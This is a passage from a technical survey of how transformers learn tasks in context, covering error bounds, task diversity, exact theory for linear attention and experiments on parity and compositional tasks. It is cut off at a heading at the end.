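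The first theorem of Shi and colleagues states that a transformer with three blocks of layers can approximate this predictor, so it concerns only what a transformer can represent. The second bounds the error of whichever network in a suitable class has the lowest training loss. With Γ training prompts, each from a different random task, and n noiseless examples per prompt, the error is at most of order

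n^(−1/3) + (n²/Γ)^(2/(q+2)), with q = d_f + 3d_x/a

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_x is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the smoothness of the functions. This theorem goes beyond representation, but it does not show that gradient descent would find the network with the lowest loss.

The first term depends only on prompt length, and no dimension appears in its exponent. The dimensions affect only the second term, which more training tasks can reduce. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the learning needed for a new task can happen during pretraining.

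The number of training tasks required can be very large. For the two-dimensional family of quadratics, d_f is 2, d_x is 5 and a is 1, so q is 17 and the exponent of the second term is 2/19. Halving that term takes about 700 times as many tasks. This is an upper bound, and the experiment suggests that real networks need far fewer.

The rate for the prompt length is not always an improvement either. When a is 1, a standard method that learns each smooth function from scratch has an error of order n^(−2/(2+d_x)). With 20 input dimensions this is roughly n^(−0.09), much slower than n^(−1/3). With fewer than four dimensions, learning from scratch has the faster guaranteed rate, so the theorem shows no benefit from shared structure in that case.

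### Concept subspaces in language models

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) look for shared low-dimensional structure inside language models. They start from linear tasks whose d-dimensional vectors all lie in an r-dimensional subspace, which they call the concept subspace. Their main theorem analyses ridge regression as a stand-in for the transformer, so it does not address what training finds or what a transformer can represent.

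They show that ridge regression's prediction splits exactly into two parts. One is a regression on the r relevant coordinates, whose error depends on r and not on d. The other is leakage from the irrelevant coordinates, which arises because relevant and irrelevant inputs are slightly correlated in any finite set of examples. The bound on the leakage grows with the total variance of the irrelevant inputs, so this term can be large in the example with 1,000 inputs, of which only two matter. Ordinary ridge regression therefore does not get the full benefit of the concept subspace. A Bayesian predictor that knows the subspace has no leakage, so the benefit depends on having learned the subspace beforehand.

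Tang and colleagues also prove that the data are sufficient to identify the subspace. For each task, the average of xy equals the covariance matrix of the inputs times the task vector. If the covariance is known, r linearly independent tasks are enough to determine the subspace, whatever the value of d. The averages have to be taken within each task, because the average of xy over all tasks is zero when the task vectors have mean zero.

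They gave the language model Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and used 34 relations in all. They looked for a small subspace of the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) that varied with the relation. At layer 30, a subspace of 73 dimensions out of 4,096 met their criterion. They then ran the model on prompts with inconsistent examples and replaced part of its activations with the corresponding part from a consistent prompt for the same query.

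| Activations replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% |

The model's accuracy was 66% when all the examples were consistent, so the small subspace restored nearly 79% of the difference. Tang and colleagues also transferred activations from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for another. The model switched to the transferred relation in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, but in only 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size.

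The experiments show that a small part of the activations has a large effect on the answer, but they are weaker evidence that this part represents the task. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and by layer 30 the model may already have computed the answer, so the transferred activations could contain "Paris" instead of the rule "name the capital". These relations were also almost certainly in the model's training data, and the recognition account predicts a compact internal signal for a familiar task just as well. Separating the two explanations would require testing the model on a new relation built from features it had seen in training.

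## The view that success depends on how many tasks are seen and how well they match the new one

A network can learn the features that tasks share only if it is trained on enough tasks, and those features help with a new task only if that task uses them too. The statistical account of in-context learning studies both conditions. It treats each training task as one draw from a distribution of tasks, much as an opinion poll treats each respondent as one draw from a population. More prompts about the same tasks give more precise information about those tasks but little about others, just as interviewing the same respondents again gives little information about the rest of the population.

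### Bounds on the error for unseen tasks

In *Transformers as Algorithms*, Li, Ildiz and colleagues (2023) treat a transformer as a learning algorithm that takes the examples in a prompt and produces a rule for predicting the next output. Training searches for the best algorithm the network can represent. They can then use statistical learning theory to bound how much worse the chosen algorithm does on new data than on the training data.

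The theory normally assumes independent observations, but each example in a prompt affects all the later predictions. Li and colleagues therefore require stability: replacing one of the m examples in a prompt may change the expected loss by at most K/m, for some constant K. They prove that a transformer with D layers meets this requirement, with K proportional to

((1 + Γ)e^Γ)^D

where Γ here limits the size of the attention weights. They argue that the exponential growth with depth is not prohibitive, because typical transformers are not very deep. Yet with Γ = 1 and 12 layers the factor is already about 670 million, far too large for a useful guarantee. Their measurements are more encouraging. When they replaced one example with another that had the wrong label, the network's error rose less in longer prompts.

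Suppose training uses M tasks, with one prompt of n examples for each, and the network has p weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the expected loss on the training tasks then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most the order of √(p/(nM)). Using more prompts per task lowers this bound further. For unseen tasks from the same distribution, the bound has an additional term of order √(p/M), which doesn't depend on the prompt length or the number of prompts per task, so only more tasks can reduce it.

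#### Why the bound asks for so many tasks

Li and colleagues compared the bound with experiments on noiseless linear tasks in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. They used a 12-layer network like that of Garg and colleagues, with 9.5 million weights, and trained it on d², 2d² or 5d² tasks, where d is the dimension, with unlimited prompts for each. In 20 dimensions, the largest number of tasks is 2,000, which makes the term √(p/M) about 69. The theorem assumes that the loss never exceeds 1, so the bound gives no information here.

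Curves for the three dimensions nearly coincided whenever n/d and M/d² were the same, so the measured error depended on d²/M, not p/M. Networks had similar errors even when one had up to 64 times as many weights as another. Li and colleagues suggest that training favours an algorithm determined by the training tasks alone, but leave the explanation to later work.

The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every network of a given size, including one that memorizes its training tasks. In principle, 9.5 million weights could store hundreds of thousands of 20-dimensional task vectors, and a network that used them this way could perform perfectly in training and badly on new tasks. A bound based on the number of weights cannot rule this out. The experiments therefore suggest that training itself leads the network away from memorizing, which the account based on simple general rules is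 meant to explain.

The networks still used more tasks than the problem requires. Someone who knew that the tasks were linear would only need to estimate the covariance of the task vectors, which takes on the order of d tasks. In 20 dimensions, that is about 20 tasks instead of 400. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold that grew in proportion to d, but they measured a different quantity, the point at which extra data begins to move a network towards ridge regression.

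In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 tasks in 5 dimensions, all with vectors of length 1. The error was larger on test tasks that were farther from the nearest training task. Ridge regression treats all directions alike, so its error would not depend on this distance. With so few training tasks, the network seems to have relied at least partly on recognising them.

### An exact theory for one layer of linear attention

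A bound only limits the error. Lu and colleagues calculated the error itself for one-layer linear attention trained on a finite list of Gaussian tasks. Their calculation lets the dimension d grow without limit while three ratios stay fixed:

- α = n/d, where n is the number of examples in a prompt
- κ = M/d, where M is the number of distinct training tasks
- τ = N/d², where N is the total number of training prompts

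Each ratio compares an amount of data with the number of unknowns the data must determine. A task vector has d coordinates, so a prompt needs on the order of d examples. Learning how task vectors vary in d directions takes on the order of d training tasks. The matrix Γ that the layer learns has about d² entries, and each training prompt supplies one equation for them.

The prediction is a linear function of the entries of Γ, so training the layer amounts to solving one large regression problem. This allowed Lu and colleagues to use random matrix theory, which describes the typical behaviour of large matrices with random entries. Some steps of the derivation are heuristic, but the results agree closely with their simulations.

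#### A case with 100 dimensions

Suppose that d is 100, the noise variance ρ is 0.01, the prompts are very long, and every prompt has a new task. The error on unseen tasks, if training uses no weight penalty, is

1 − τ + ρ/(1 − τ) for τ < 1, and ρτ/(τ − 1) for τ > 1

on a scale where always answering zero scores 1.01.

| Training prompts | τ | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
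| 9,000 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 9,900 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 10,100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 11,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.02 |

The error falls, rises to infinity at 10,000 prompts, and falls again, a pattern statisticians call double descent. At the peak there are as many equations as unknowns, so only one matrix fits all the training answers. That matrix fits their noise too, which usually requires very large entries. A penalty on large weights lowers the peak.

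Now keep 20,000 prompts and limit the number of distinct tasks. For more than 100 tasks, the formula is

ρ + ρκ/((κ − 1)(τ − 1))

which gives an error of 0.12 with 110 tasks, 0.04 with 150 and 0.03 with 200. With an unlimited number it is 0.02, so most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred tasks. With 100 tasks or fewer, the error grows without limit as the prompts get longer. In the directions that no training task uses, an unpenalised fit can give enormous weights to tiny sampling errors. Lu and colleagues describe the divergence as a peculiarity of training without a penalty.

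#### The change at one task per dimension

To separate memorising from generalising, Lu and colleagues subtract the error on training tasks from the error on unseen ones. Letey gives a simple form of the result for large α and τ. The gap is

(1 − κ)(1 + ρ/(1 + ρ)) for κ < 1, and 0 for κ > 1

In 100 dimensions, it is about 0.5 with 50 tasks and 0.1 with 90, and it disappears with more than 100. Lu and colleagues call this a phase transition.

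Geometry explains where the transition occurs. Fifty random vectors span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, so on average half of a new task vector lies outside their span, where linear attention fails. A little over 100 random vectors span the whole space. With prompts of ordinary length, the transition is less abrupt, and for large κ the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/κ, far faster than the memorising predictor's gap.

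Longer prompts do not always help in this model. For some combinations of noise and number of tasks, the error is lowest at a finite prompt length and rises as the prompt gets longer.

Lu and colleagues also trained networks with softmax attention, some with the fully connected layers of an ordinary transformer. Double descent occurred in these networks too, and the number of prompts at which training could no longer fit every answer grew as d to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, close to the predicted 2. In a two-block network, the gap between unseen and training tasks approached zero with slightly fewer than d training tasks. Unusually, training typically repeated a fixed set of prompts for 10,000 rounds. Language models see mostly fresh text, and Lu and colleagues think double descent is unlikely to occur in their training.

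The theory describes the weights at the end of training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* adds an exact solution for how the weights change during training on a finite number of examples. *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) extends the approach to models that take several reasoning steps before answering. It reports that training on more tasks widens the range over which adding reasoning steps helps.

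### Training tasks that differ from the test tasks

In the calculations so far, new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Letey and colleagues let the two distributions have different covariance matrices, C_train and C_test. Some directions can then be common in training and rare in the test, or the reverse. They prove that the error on unseen tasks splits into two parts:

error = e_scalar + (1/d) tr(C_test K)

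The first part depends on C_test only through its total variance. The second is their measure of misalignment. The matrix K depends on the training data and gives the cost of each unit of test variance in each direction. When τ is above 1,

K = qF(σ) − σ²F′(σ), with σ = (ρ + c_train)/α

Here c_train is the average variance of the training tasks per direction, and q is an error term from the limited number of prompts. F(σ) is the typical value of (R + σI)⁻¹, where R is the covariance matrix calculated from the actual training tasks, and F′ is the derivative of F. Longer prompts make σ smaller, which lets the layer use weaker directions.

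With unlimited prompts and tasks, K becomes simple. In a direction where the training tasks have variance s, the cost is

(σ/(s + σ))²

For α = 2, ρ = 0.01 and c_train = 1, σ is 0.505. The error is 0.04 if s, the training tasks' variation in a given direction, is 2, and 0.70 if s is 0.1. It reaches 1, a complete loss of the signal, if the training tasks never vary in that direction.

#### How well the measure predicts transformers

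To test the measure outside linear attention, Letey and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer on tasks in 20 dimensions and varied the test covariance. The rank correlation between the measure and the transformer's error was 0.99. A much simpler measure, the trace of C_test multiplied by the inverse of C_train, had a correlation of 0.96, while centred kernel alignment, a general-purpose measure of similarity, had a correlation of 0.39.

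The theory thus carries over well in this setting, but if the aim is only to rank test distributions, the full formula is little better than the simple trace. The test also favoured the theory, because all the test covariances varied along the same axes as the training covariance and the tasks were still linear.

#### When more tasks or a wider spread hurts

Letey and colleagues used training tasks whose variance decreased steadily from the strongest direction to the weakest. As the number of training tasks rose, the error fell on test tasks with the same covariance, but it could rise on test tasks that were poorly aligned with the training tasks.

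In linear attention, each direction the layer uses adds some sampling error to its answer. The layer uses more directions as the number of training tasks grows, but for a test task in a very weak direction, this adds error without improving the answer. With α = 2 and unlimited training data, the squared error on such a task is about 1.2, compared with 1.0 for always answering zero.

Training tasks can also be too varied when there are few of them. In another calculation, Letey and colleagues fixed the test distribution and looked for the training distribution that gives the lowest error on it. With few training tasks, it was better to concentrate them in the main directions more strongly than the test tasks were, rather than copy the test distribution. The layer then learned a few important directions well instead of many badly. The advantage faded as the number of tasks grew, and too much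 concentration raised the error because the training tasks covered too few directions.

### A condition for transfer between linear systems

When each output is a single number, covariances are enough to describe how well the training tasks match the new one, but when the output is a vector, the structure of the tasks matters too. *In-Context Learning of Linear Systems* (Cole, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the network has to solve a system of linear equations Ay = x. The matrix A defines the task, and each example pairs an x with its solution y. The task can also be written as y = Bx, where B is the inverse of A.

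Their one-layer linear transformer learns two matrices, P and Q. With standardised inputs and a long enough prompt, it outputs PBQx. It solves a task perfectly if PBQ = B, which is true for every B when P and Q are both the identity. Other choices of P and Q may solve all the training tasks but fail on new ones.

Cole and colleagues call the training distribution diverse relative to a test distribution if every pair (P, Q) that is optimal for the training tasks, given unlimited data, is also optimal for the test tasks. They prove that the error on the test tasks then goes to zero as the number of tasks and the length of the prompts grow. This definition comes close to restating what success means. They also give a more useful test that requires only the training tasks. They multiply each training matrix by the inverse of every other. If the only matrices that commute with all these products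 (give the same result when multiplied in either order) are multiples of the identity, the transformer will generalise to any test distribution of invertible matrices within the theorem's size limits.

#### One set of tasks that fails and one that passes

Suppose every training task is a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix, so each output coordinate is a multiple of the corresponding input coordinate. Let P be diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and let Q be diagonal with entries 1 and ½. For any diagonal B, the doubling and halving cancel, so this pair fits every training task exactly. If the new task is to swap the two coordinates, the input (1, 0) should give (0, 1), but the transformer outputs (0, 2). For (0, 1), it outputs (½, 0) instead of (1, 0). More diagonal tasks or longer prompts would not rule out this pair.

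Three training tasks are enough to rule it out: the identity, the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 2, and the matrix that swaps the two coordinates. Any matrix that commutes with the second task must be diagonal, and if it also commutes with the swap, its diagonal entries must be equal. P is therefore a multiple of the identity, Q cancels it, and the transformer can solve every invertible 2 × 2 system.

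The layer can even solve a quarter turn, which sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0). No linear combination of the three training matrices produces a quarter turn, because all three are symmetric, so the span theorem for single-number outputs does not carry over directly. An invertible matrix already involves every input and output direction. Since none are missing, the training tasks only have to determine how P and Q scale and mix them.

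#### In what sense the condition is necessary

Cole and colleagues describe task diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but it is necessary only in the worst case. Without it, some weights perform perfectly in training but fail at test time, though training may happen to produce better ones.

Their experiments in 10 dimensions compared training tasks that meet the condition with tasks that do not. They trained on multiples of the identity, which do not meet it, and tested on more varied matrices. A transformer that started near P = Q = I generalised to the new tasks, but one that started near a different optimal pair did worse on them. When they trained instead on random symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 1 and 2, the error on matrices with other eigenvalues was almost the same as on new draws from the training distribution.

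Even after training on diverse tasks, the transformer failed when Cole and colleagues changed the inputs so that their coordinates were correlated. Similarly, one-layer linear attention gives wrong answers when every input doubles in size.

### Measurements on classification

The same questions arise in classification. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (Frei and Vardi, 2024) gives guarantees on how many training tasks and examples a one-layer linear transformer needs to separate two clouds of points. The clouds are Gaussian, centred at μ and −μ, and each task has a different μ of length R. A larger R puts the clouds further apart.

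Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng tested this setting in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (April 2026). Their main model has one trained matrix, W. It averages yᵢxᵢ over the examples, where each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, to get an estimate μ̂ of μ. It then classifies the query by the sign of μ̂ · Wx_query. They varied the dimension from 50 to 1,000, the number of examples from 5 to 80, and the number of tasks in each training step from 50 to 2,000.

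| Dimension | Examples | Tasks per step | R | Accuracy on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.1 | Levels off at about 95% |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.45 | Quickly reaches 100% |
| 500 | 5 | 1,000 | 6.45 | Rises from 75% to 99% in 20 steps |
| 500 | 20 | 50 | 6.45 | Rises from 56% to 100% in 25 steps |
| 500 | 20 | 2,000 | 6.45 | Starts at about 98% |

A short calculation suggests that the trained model's 95% in the first row is the limit set by its 20 examples, although Chandrupatla and colleagues interpret it as difficulty in generalising. If W is the identity, the score of a query from the positive cloud has mean R² and variance R² + (R² + d)/n. With d = 50 dimensions, n = 20 examples and R = 2.1, the score has the right sign about 95% of the time. The trained model already matches this, so training on more tasks could not have helped.

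The number of tasks per step mainly affected how many steps the model needed. Every step used new tasks, so even with 50 per step the model had seen about 1,250 by the time it reached 100%. These experiments do not show what happens when training repeats a short list of tasks, which is the case needed to tell memorising from generalising. Comparing a fixed R with one that grows with the dimension is also uninformative in the tests with 500 dimensions, because the two values were nearly equal (6.45 and 6.7).

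Separation mattered much more. With 1,500 dimensions, 20 examples and 20% of all labels flipped, accuracy was about 50% for R = 1.35 and 80% for R = 8.97. The highest possible accuracy was 80% because a fifth of the test labels were wrong.

*In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact theory for a related problem, in which the label is random and its probability depends on w·x. It uses the same ratios α and τ and a new task for every prompt. Its formula separates two sources of noise in the model's output. Longer test prompts remove the noise that comes from estimating the task from a limited number of examples, but a test prompt, however long, can't remove the noise that comes from uneven weights left by a limited number of training prompts.

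Classification also changes what happens when training data are scarce. Below a critical value of τ, unpenalised training has no finite solution, because some set of weights separates all the training labels perfectly and making those weights larger keeps lowering the loss. The critical value is 2 if the labels are purely random, and Rysmakhanov and colleagues expect it to rise as the labels become more predictable.

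### What a model without room for a list leaves out

The best matrix for one-layer linear attention depends on little more than the covariance of the training tasks. The layer can therefore ignore directions that were missing from training, but it cannot compare the prompt with a list of tasks and pick the closest one. So "memorisation" in the theory of Lu and colleagues is a much weaker ability than the memorising predictor has.

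This affects the predicted number of tasks. In 8 dimensions, linear attention stops favouring its training tasks at about 8 tasks, whereas the deep transformers of Raventós and colleagues needed more than 16,000 to cross their threshold. The theory correctly predicts that the number grows in proportion to the dimension, but its estimate is too low by a factor of about 2,000. The softmax network that Lu and colleagues tested generalised at around one task per dimension, but it had only two blocks and trained on at most 64,000 distinct prompts. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues trained on 128 million, which gave them far more opportunity to learn the list of training tasks.

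The theory also cannot explain why a network generalises first and memorises later when it has many more tasks than dimensions, because linear attention has no list-based solution to move towards. A single matrix cannot reproduce the competition between separate circuits that Gibson and colleagues found.

The exact theory may still describe an early stage of training in larger networks, as kernel regression does in Turnbull and Simon's analysis, if those networks begin with something close to linear attention. The statistical account would then explain how many tasks this stage needs and how well they must match the new one. How long the stage lasts would depend on how hard the list is to learn, which a covariance matrix cannot show.

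## The view that unseen tasks are new combinations of learned steps

Many tasks consist of several steps, and on this view an unseen task can be a new arrangement of familiar ones. For example, someone who can translate English into French and French into German can also translate English into German by way of French, even without having practised the two steps together. Each step works on the result of the one before, whereas in the account based on shared features, a new task is often a weighted sum of known patterns.

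The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of steps in a task, so a network that learned only a few kinds of step could solve a very large number of tasks. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how many training tasks a network should need to do this. In their framework, a task has T steps and each step uses one of D possible subtasks, so there are D^T tasks. With four subtasks and ten steps, there are more than a million.

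### Why a few training tasks can be enough

A task in this framework turns an input x into a series of outputs y₁, …, y_T. The subtask at step t determines y_t from x and the earlier outputs. Each example in the prompt includes all T outputs. The intermediate steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought.

Abedsoltan and colleagues proved that there is a learner that needs only

n = D ln(100DT)

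training tasks, drawn uniformly at random, to identify an unseen task with a probability of at least 98%. The learner needs unlimited examples of each training task, and at least 2 ln(100Tn)/c² examples of the new task in the prompt. The number c measures how far apart two subtasks at the same step are, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The proof requires training to include every subtask at every position. The chance that n random tasks all lack a particular subtask at a particular position is (1 − 1/D)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−n/D). There are DT combinations of subtask and position, so the chance of missing at least one is less than DT·e^(−n/D). Setting this bound to 1% gives the formula. The logarithm comes from sampling tasks at random. Someone who could choose the training tasks would need only D of them, chosen so that no two share a subtask at any position.

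Once training has covered every subtask, the learner handles a new task one step at a time. It compares the first outputs in the prompt with the subtasks it knows for step one, keeps the one that fits, and moves on to step two. This is the recognition account applied to steps instead of whole tasks. Each step has a nonzero prior probability even though the complete task has a prior probability of zero.

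The theorem proves that some learner can do this, but it doesn't prove that a trained transformer does. Abedsoltan and colleagues built their learner by hand. It has a finite list of candidate rules for each step and chooses between them with explicit statistical tests, and the proof does not involve attention or gradient descent. Theorems about training exist for narrower problems. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can bring the loss of a one-layer transformer to zero on multi-step problems about trees, and that the trained network also solves such problems for new trees. For the wider class of problems, the evidence that transformers behave like the constructed learner comes from experiments.

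### Parity, one bit at a time

The main experiments use sparse parity. The input is a string of bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a few secret positions are 1. Each set of secret positions is a different task. The chain of thought gives the parity of the bit in the first secret position, then of the bits in the first two, and so on.

Suppose there are five bits and the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4. Two examples look like this:

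| Input | Answer alone | Answer with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 01100 | 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

The running parity changes exactly when the next secret bit is 1. It changes at the second step in both examples, so the second secret bit must be 1 in both inputs, which is true only of position 3. The first and third secret bits must each be 1 in the first input and 0 in the second, which is true only of positions 1 and 4. If the steps follow the positions from left to right, two examples are enough to identify the task. If the examples showed only the answers, three of the ten possible sets would still fit: {1, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {2, 4, 5}.

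With 15 bits and 7 secret positions, there are 6,435 tasks. Here D is 15 and T is 7, so the theorem requires 15 × ln(10,500), or about 139 training tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on about 122 tasks, and it was over 95% accurate on a random sample of the roughly 6,300 tasks left out of training. If the tasks are not divided into steps, each is a single subtask with 6,435 alternatives, and the same formula gives about 86,000 random draws, enough to include practically every task.

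The number of training tasks needed barely changed as the number of secret positions rose from 3 to 7, although the number of possible tasks rose from 455 to 6,435. When the number of bits, d, rose from 10 to 20 with three secret positions, accuracy stayed similar as long as the number of training tasks grew in proportion to d ln d. This second result is less impressive for short inputs, because with 10 bits there are only 120 possible tasks, and training on 3d ln d tasks already covers 69 of them.

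The network succeeded even though its training almost certainly did not fully meet the coverage condition. If the secret positions run from left to right, as in the examples Abedsoltan and colleagues give, some subtasks are extremely rare. For example, position 9 can be the first of seven secret positions only in the task that uses positions 9 to 15, and a random sample of 122 tasks has about a 2% chance of including that task. Such subtasks are just as rare in the test, so average accuracy can be high even if the network has not learned a few of them.

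#### Evidence from inside the network

Abedsoltan and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the network works out the steps. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations while the network's weights stay fixed. The probes identified the secret position required at each step of the chain with 91% to 100% accuracy for inputs of 10, 15 and 20 bits with three secret positions.

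This is the expected result if the network first infers the subtask from the examples and then carries it out. It does not prove that the network uses the information this way, since a probe can also find information that does not affect the answer. Changing the activations and observing the output, as Gibson and colleagues did with Markov chains, would be a stronger test.

### Why models fail on parity without the steps

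In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues trained transformers on many kinds of functions of bits, using prompts that showed final answers but no intermediate steps. The transformers did very well on simple logical rules but not on parity. For the parity of two secret positions among 10 bits, their accuracy after 139 examples was 53.7%, compared with 50.6% for always giving the same answer. An ordinary feedforward network trained from scratch on the same number of examples reached 100%, so the prompt contained enough information.

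Abedsoltan and colleagues cite this result as a failure to generalise to unseen tasks, and attribute it to the number of tasks that training has to cover. That explanation does not fit the experiment, because there are only 45 ways to choose two positions out of ten. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew their training and test functions from the same 45, so training covered every task, and the networks still failed. Abedsoltan and colleagues also report that, without the steps, their own transformers struggled with new inputs even on training tasks.

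A better explanation is that finding only some of parity's secret positions barely reduces the loss. Suppose the positions are 1, 3 and 4, and a learner has found 1 and 3 but uses 5 instead of 4. Its answers on random inputs are right half the time, no better than guessing, so small changes to the weights do not reduce the loss. Bhattamishra and colleagues observed that the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights, fell almost to zero after a few iterations, but they left the exact cause open. A chain of thought lets partial progress reduce the loss, because each step has its own correct answer and depends on only one new bit.

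Several results support the idea that the obstacle lies in training rather than in what a transformer can compute:

- Bhattamishra and colleagues started every prompt with a few examples chosen to identify the function uniquely. Transformers then reached perfect accuracy on sparse parities too, without a chain of thought.
- Kim and colleagues found that a transformer trained only on parities with two secret positions out of ten had learned nothing useful after a million steps. With one other family of tasks in the mixture, it learned them in about 44,000 steps on average, and with five others in about 3,000.
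- In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers without a chain of thought learned parity in 15 of 18 runs when they had training targets besides the final answer.

That last work also found that networks trained with a chain of thought come to depend on it. They answered parity questions perfectly at lengths from 8 to 256, but their accuracy dropped to between 49% and 51% when the chain was erased.

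A network can nevertheless learn to work without writing out the steps, although its training still has to supply them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training schedule that moves the steps into the network's hidden layers in stages. It proves that a transformer trained this way learns a parity of k secret bits from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the length of the input, as it would with a written chain. The schedule takes log₂ k stages, so eight secret bits need three.

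### Leaving out a pair and leaving out a position

If coverage is what matters, we should be able to predict which unseen tasks a network will fail on. Abedsoltan and colleagues tested this with 10 bits and three secret positions, using two different gaps in the training tasks.

| Tasks left out of training | Number left out, of 120 | Accuracy on those tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks that use both bit 4 and bit 6 | 8 | 96.2% |
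| All tasks whose second secret position is bit 5 | 20 | 45.6% |

When training left out tasks that used bit 4 and bit 6 together, it still included each bit in every place where the unseen tasks needed it, and the network combined them without difficulty. In the other case, the network trained on 100 of the 120 tasks, many of which had bit 5 as the first or third secret position, but its accuracy was no better than chance when bit 5 came second.

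The coverage argument predicts both results, since it counts "use bit 5 at step two" and "use bit 5 at step three" as different subtasks. But the failure also shows that the network had learned a separate skill for each place in the sequence, which limits how far its steps can be reused. A person who had learned to combine the running parity with bit 5 at one step would do the same at any other.

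#### Is it enough to see each step once?

The theorem only requires each subtask to appear once at each position, regardless of which other subtasks appear with it. An experiment with robots suggests that real learners may need more. The tasks in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) have three parts with four options each, so there are 64 combinations. Four well-chosen tasks can include every option, and 16 can include every pair of options. Training on such a set of 16 gave a success rate of 78.2% on the other tasks, almost the same as the 78.6% from training on all 64.

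In other runs, training included every option but not every pair of options. Success on a new combination then tended to rise with the number of its pairs that had occurred in training. This is consistent with the parity experiment, where only one pair was missing, and it suggests that a network learns a step more reliably when that step appears next to many different steps in training.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) treated coverage as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. They trained transformers on sequences of functions and measured how much the frequency of each function at each position differed between training and test. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, even for networks that wrote out every step. So a step can cause errors even if it is only rare at some position, not absent. On the simplest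 functions, differences in how often pairs of functions occurred together mattered less, and only extreme differences lowered accuracy.

### Arithmetic and translation

Abedsoltan and colleagues also tested the theorem on two other families of tasks. In the arithmetic tasks, the input is a row of bits, and the task is a hidden sequence of additions and multiplications to apply from left to right. For the sequence (+, ×, +) and the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the steps are 1 + 0 = 1, then 1 × 1 = 1, then 1 + 1 = 2. With two options at each step, 25 steps make more than 33 million possible tasks. Training on a few hundred tasks was enough for the transformer to generalise to this family.

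The number of tasks needed grew with T roughly as the theorem predicts, in proportion to D ln(DT). For two subtasks and 25 steps, the formula says the constructed learner would need 2 × ln(5,000), or about 17 tasks, but the transformer used more than ten times as many. The theorem assumes unlimited examples of every training task, whereas the arithmetic experiments divided 25,000 training examples among all the tasks.

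In the translation tasks, the network translates a word through a chain of languages. For the sequence English, French, German, French, "butterfly" becomes "papillon", then "Schmetterling", then "papillon" again. A few hundred training tasks were again enough for the network to generalize across a family of about a million. The number of training tasks needed grew with the number of languages as the theory predicts. But it grew in proportion to the length of the chain, whereas the theory predicts logarithmic growth.

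Abedsoltan and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate along the chain. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, a chain of ten steps fails almost 10% of the time. To keep overall accuracy constant, a network must make each step more reliable as the chain gets longer, which may take more training tasks. The theorem cannot account for this, because its learner identifies the training subtasks perfectly.

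The count of a million tasks also overstates how different the translation tasks are. If every word has one translation in each language, the last word depends only on the last language. The tasks differ in their intermediate words, but judged by the final answer alone, there are only as many different tasks as there are languages.

### Composing functions that the prompt names

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) had earlier studied how transformers combine steps when they don't have to infer those steps from examples. Each prompt named five functions in order and gave a string of six symbols. Most of the functions used a fixed table to replace every symbol with another, and one, the identity, left the string unchanged. With five options at each of five positions, there were 3,125 possible sequences of functions.

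Networks that wrote out the result of each function learned to carry out nearly all 3,125 sequences after training on between 30 and 100 of them. For a problem of this size, the theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues gives 5 × ln(2,500), or about 39 sequences. The prompt states the task, so this is not in-context learning in the usual sense, but the agreement still supports the coverage argument, which depends mainly on the network having seen every step in training.

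The argument leaves out the effect of architecture. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs on 50 sequences in the same format, and the better LSTMs reproduced these almost perfectly. On unseen sequences, none exceeded 28.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM did better than transformers at inferring a concept from a prompt, so neither architecture is better at every kind of in-context task. Ramesh and colleagues think attention gives transformers the advantage on unseen sequences. In a one-layer transformer, they found that attention selected the next function's name and the string to apply it to, and that the fully connected layer then applied the function.

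The other result is a bigger problem for the coverage argument. Ramesh and colleagues also trained transformers on 21 sequences in which at most one function was not the identity. These sequences include every function at its own position and the identity at every position, so coverage is complete and the constructed learner would succeed. The transformers learned the individual functions but did poorly on sequences that combined four or five of them. They handled most sequences only when their training examples combined at least three functions. Complete coverage is therefore not enough for a transformer, which must also learn to apply a step to the result of other steps.

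#### When the network gives only the final result

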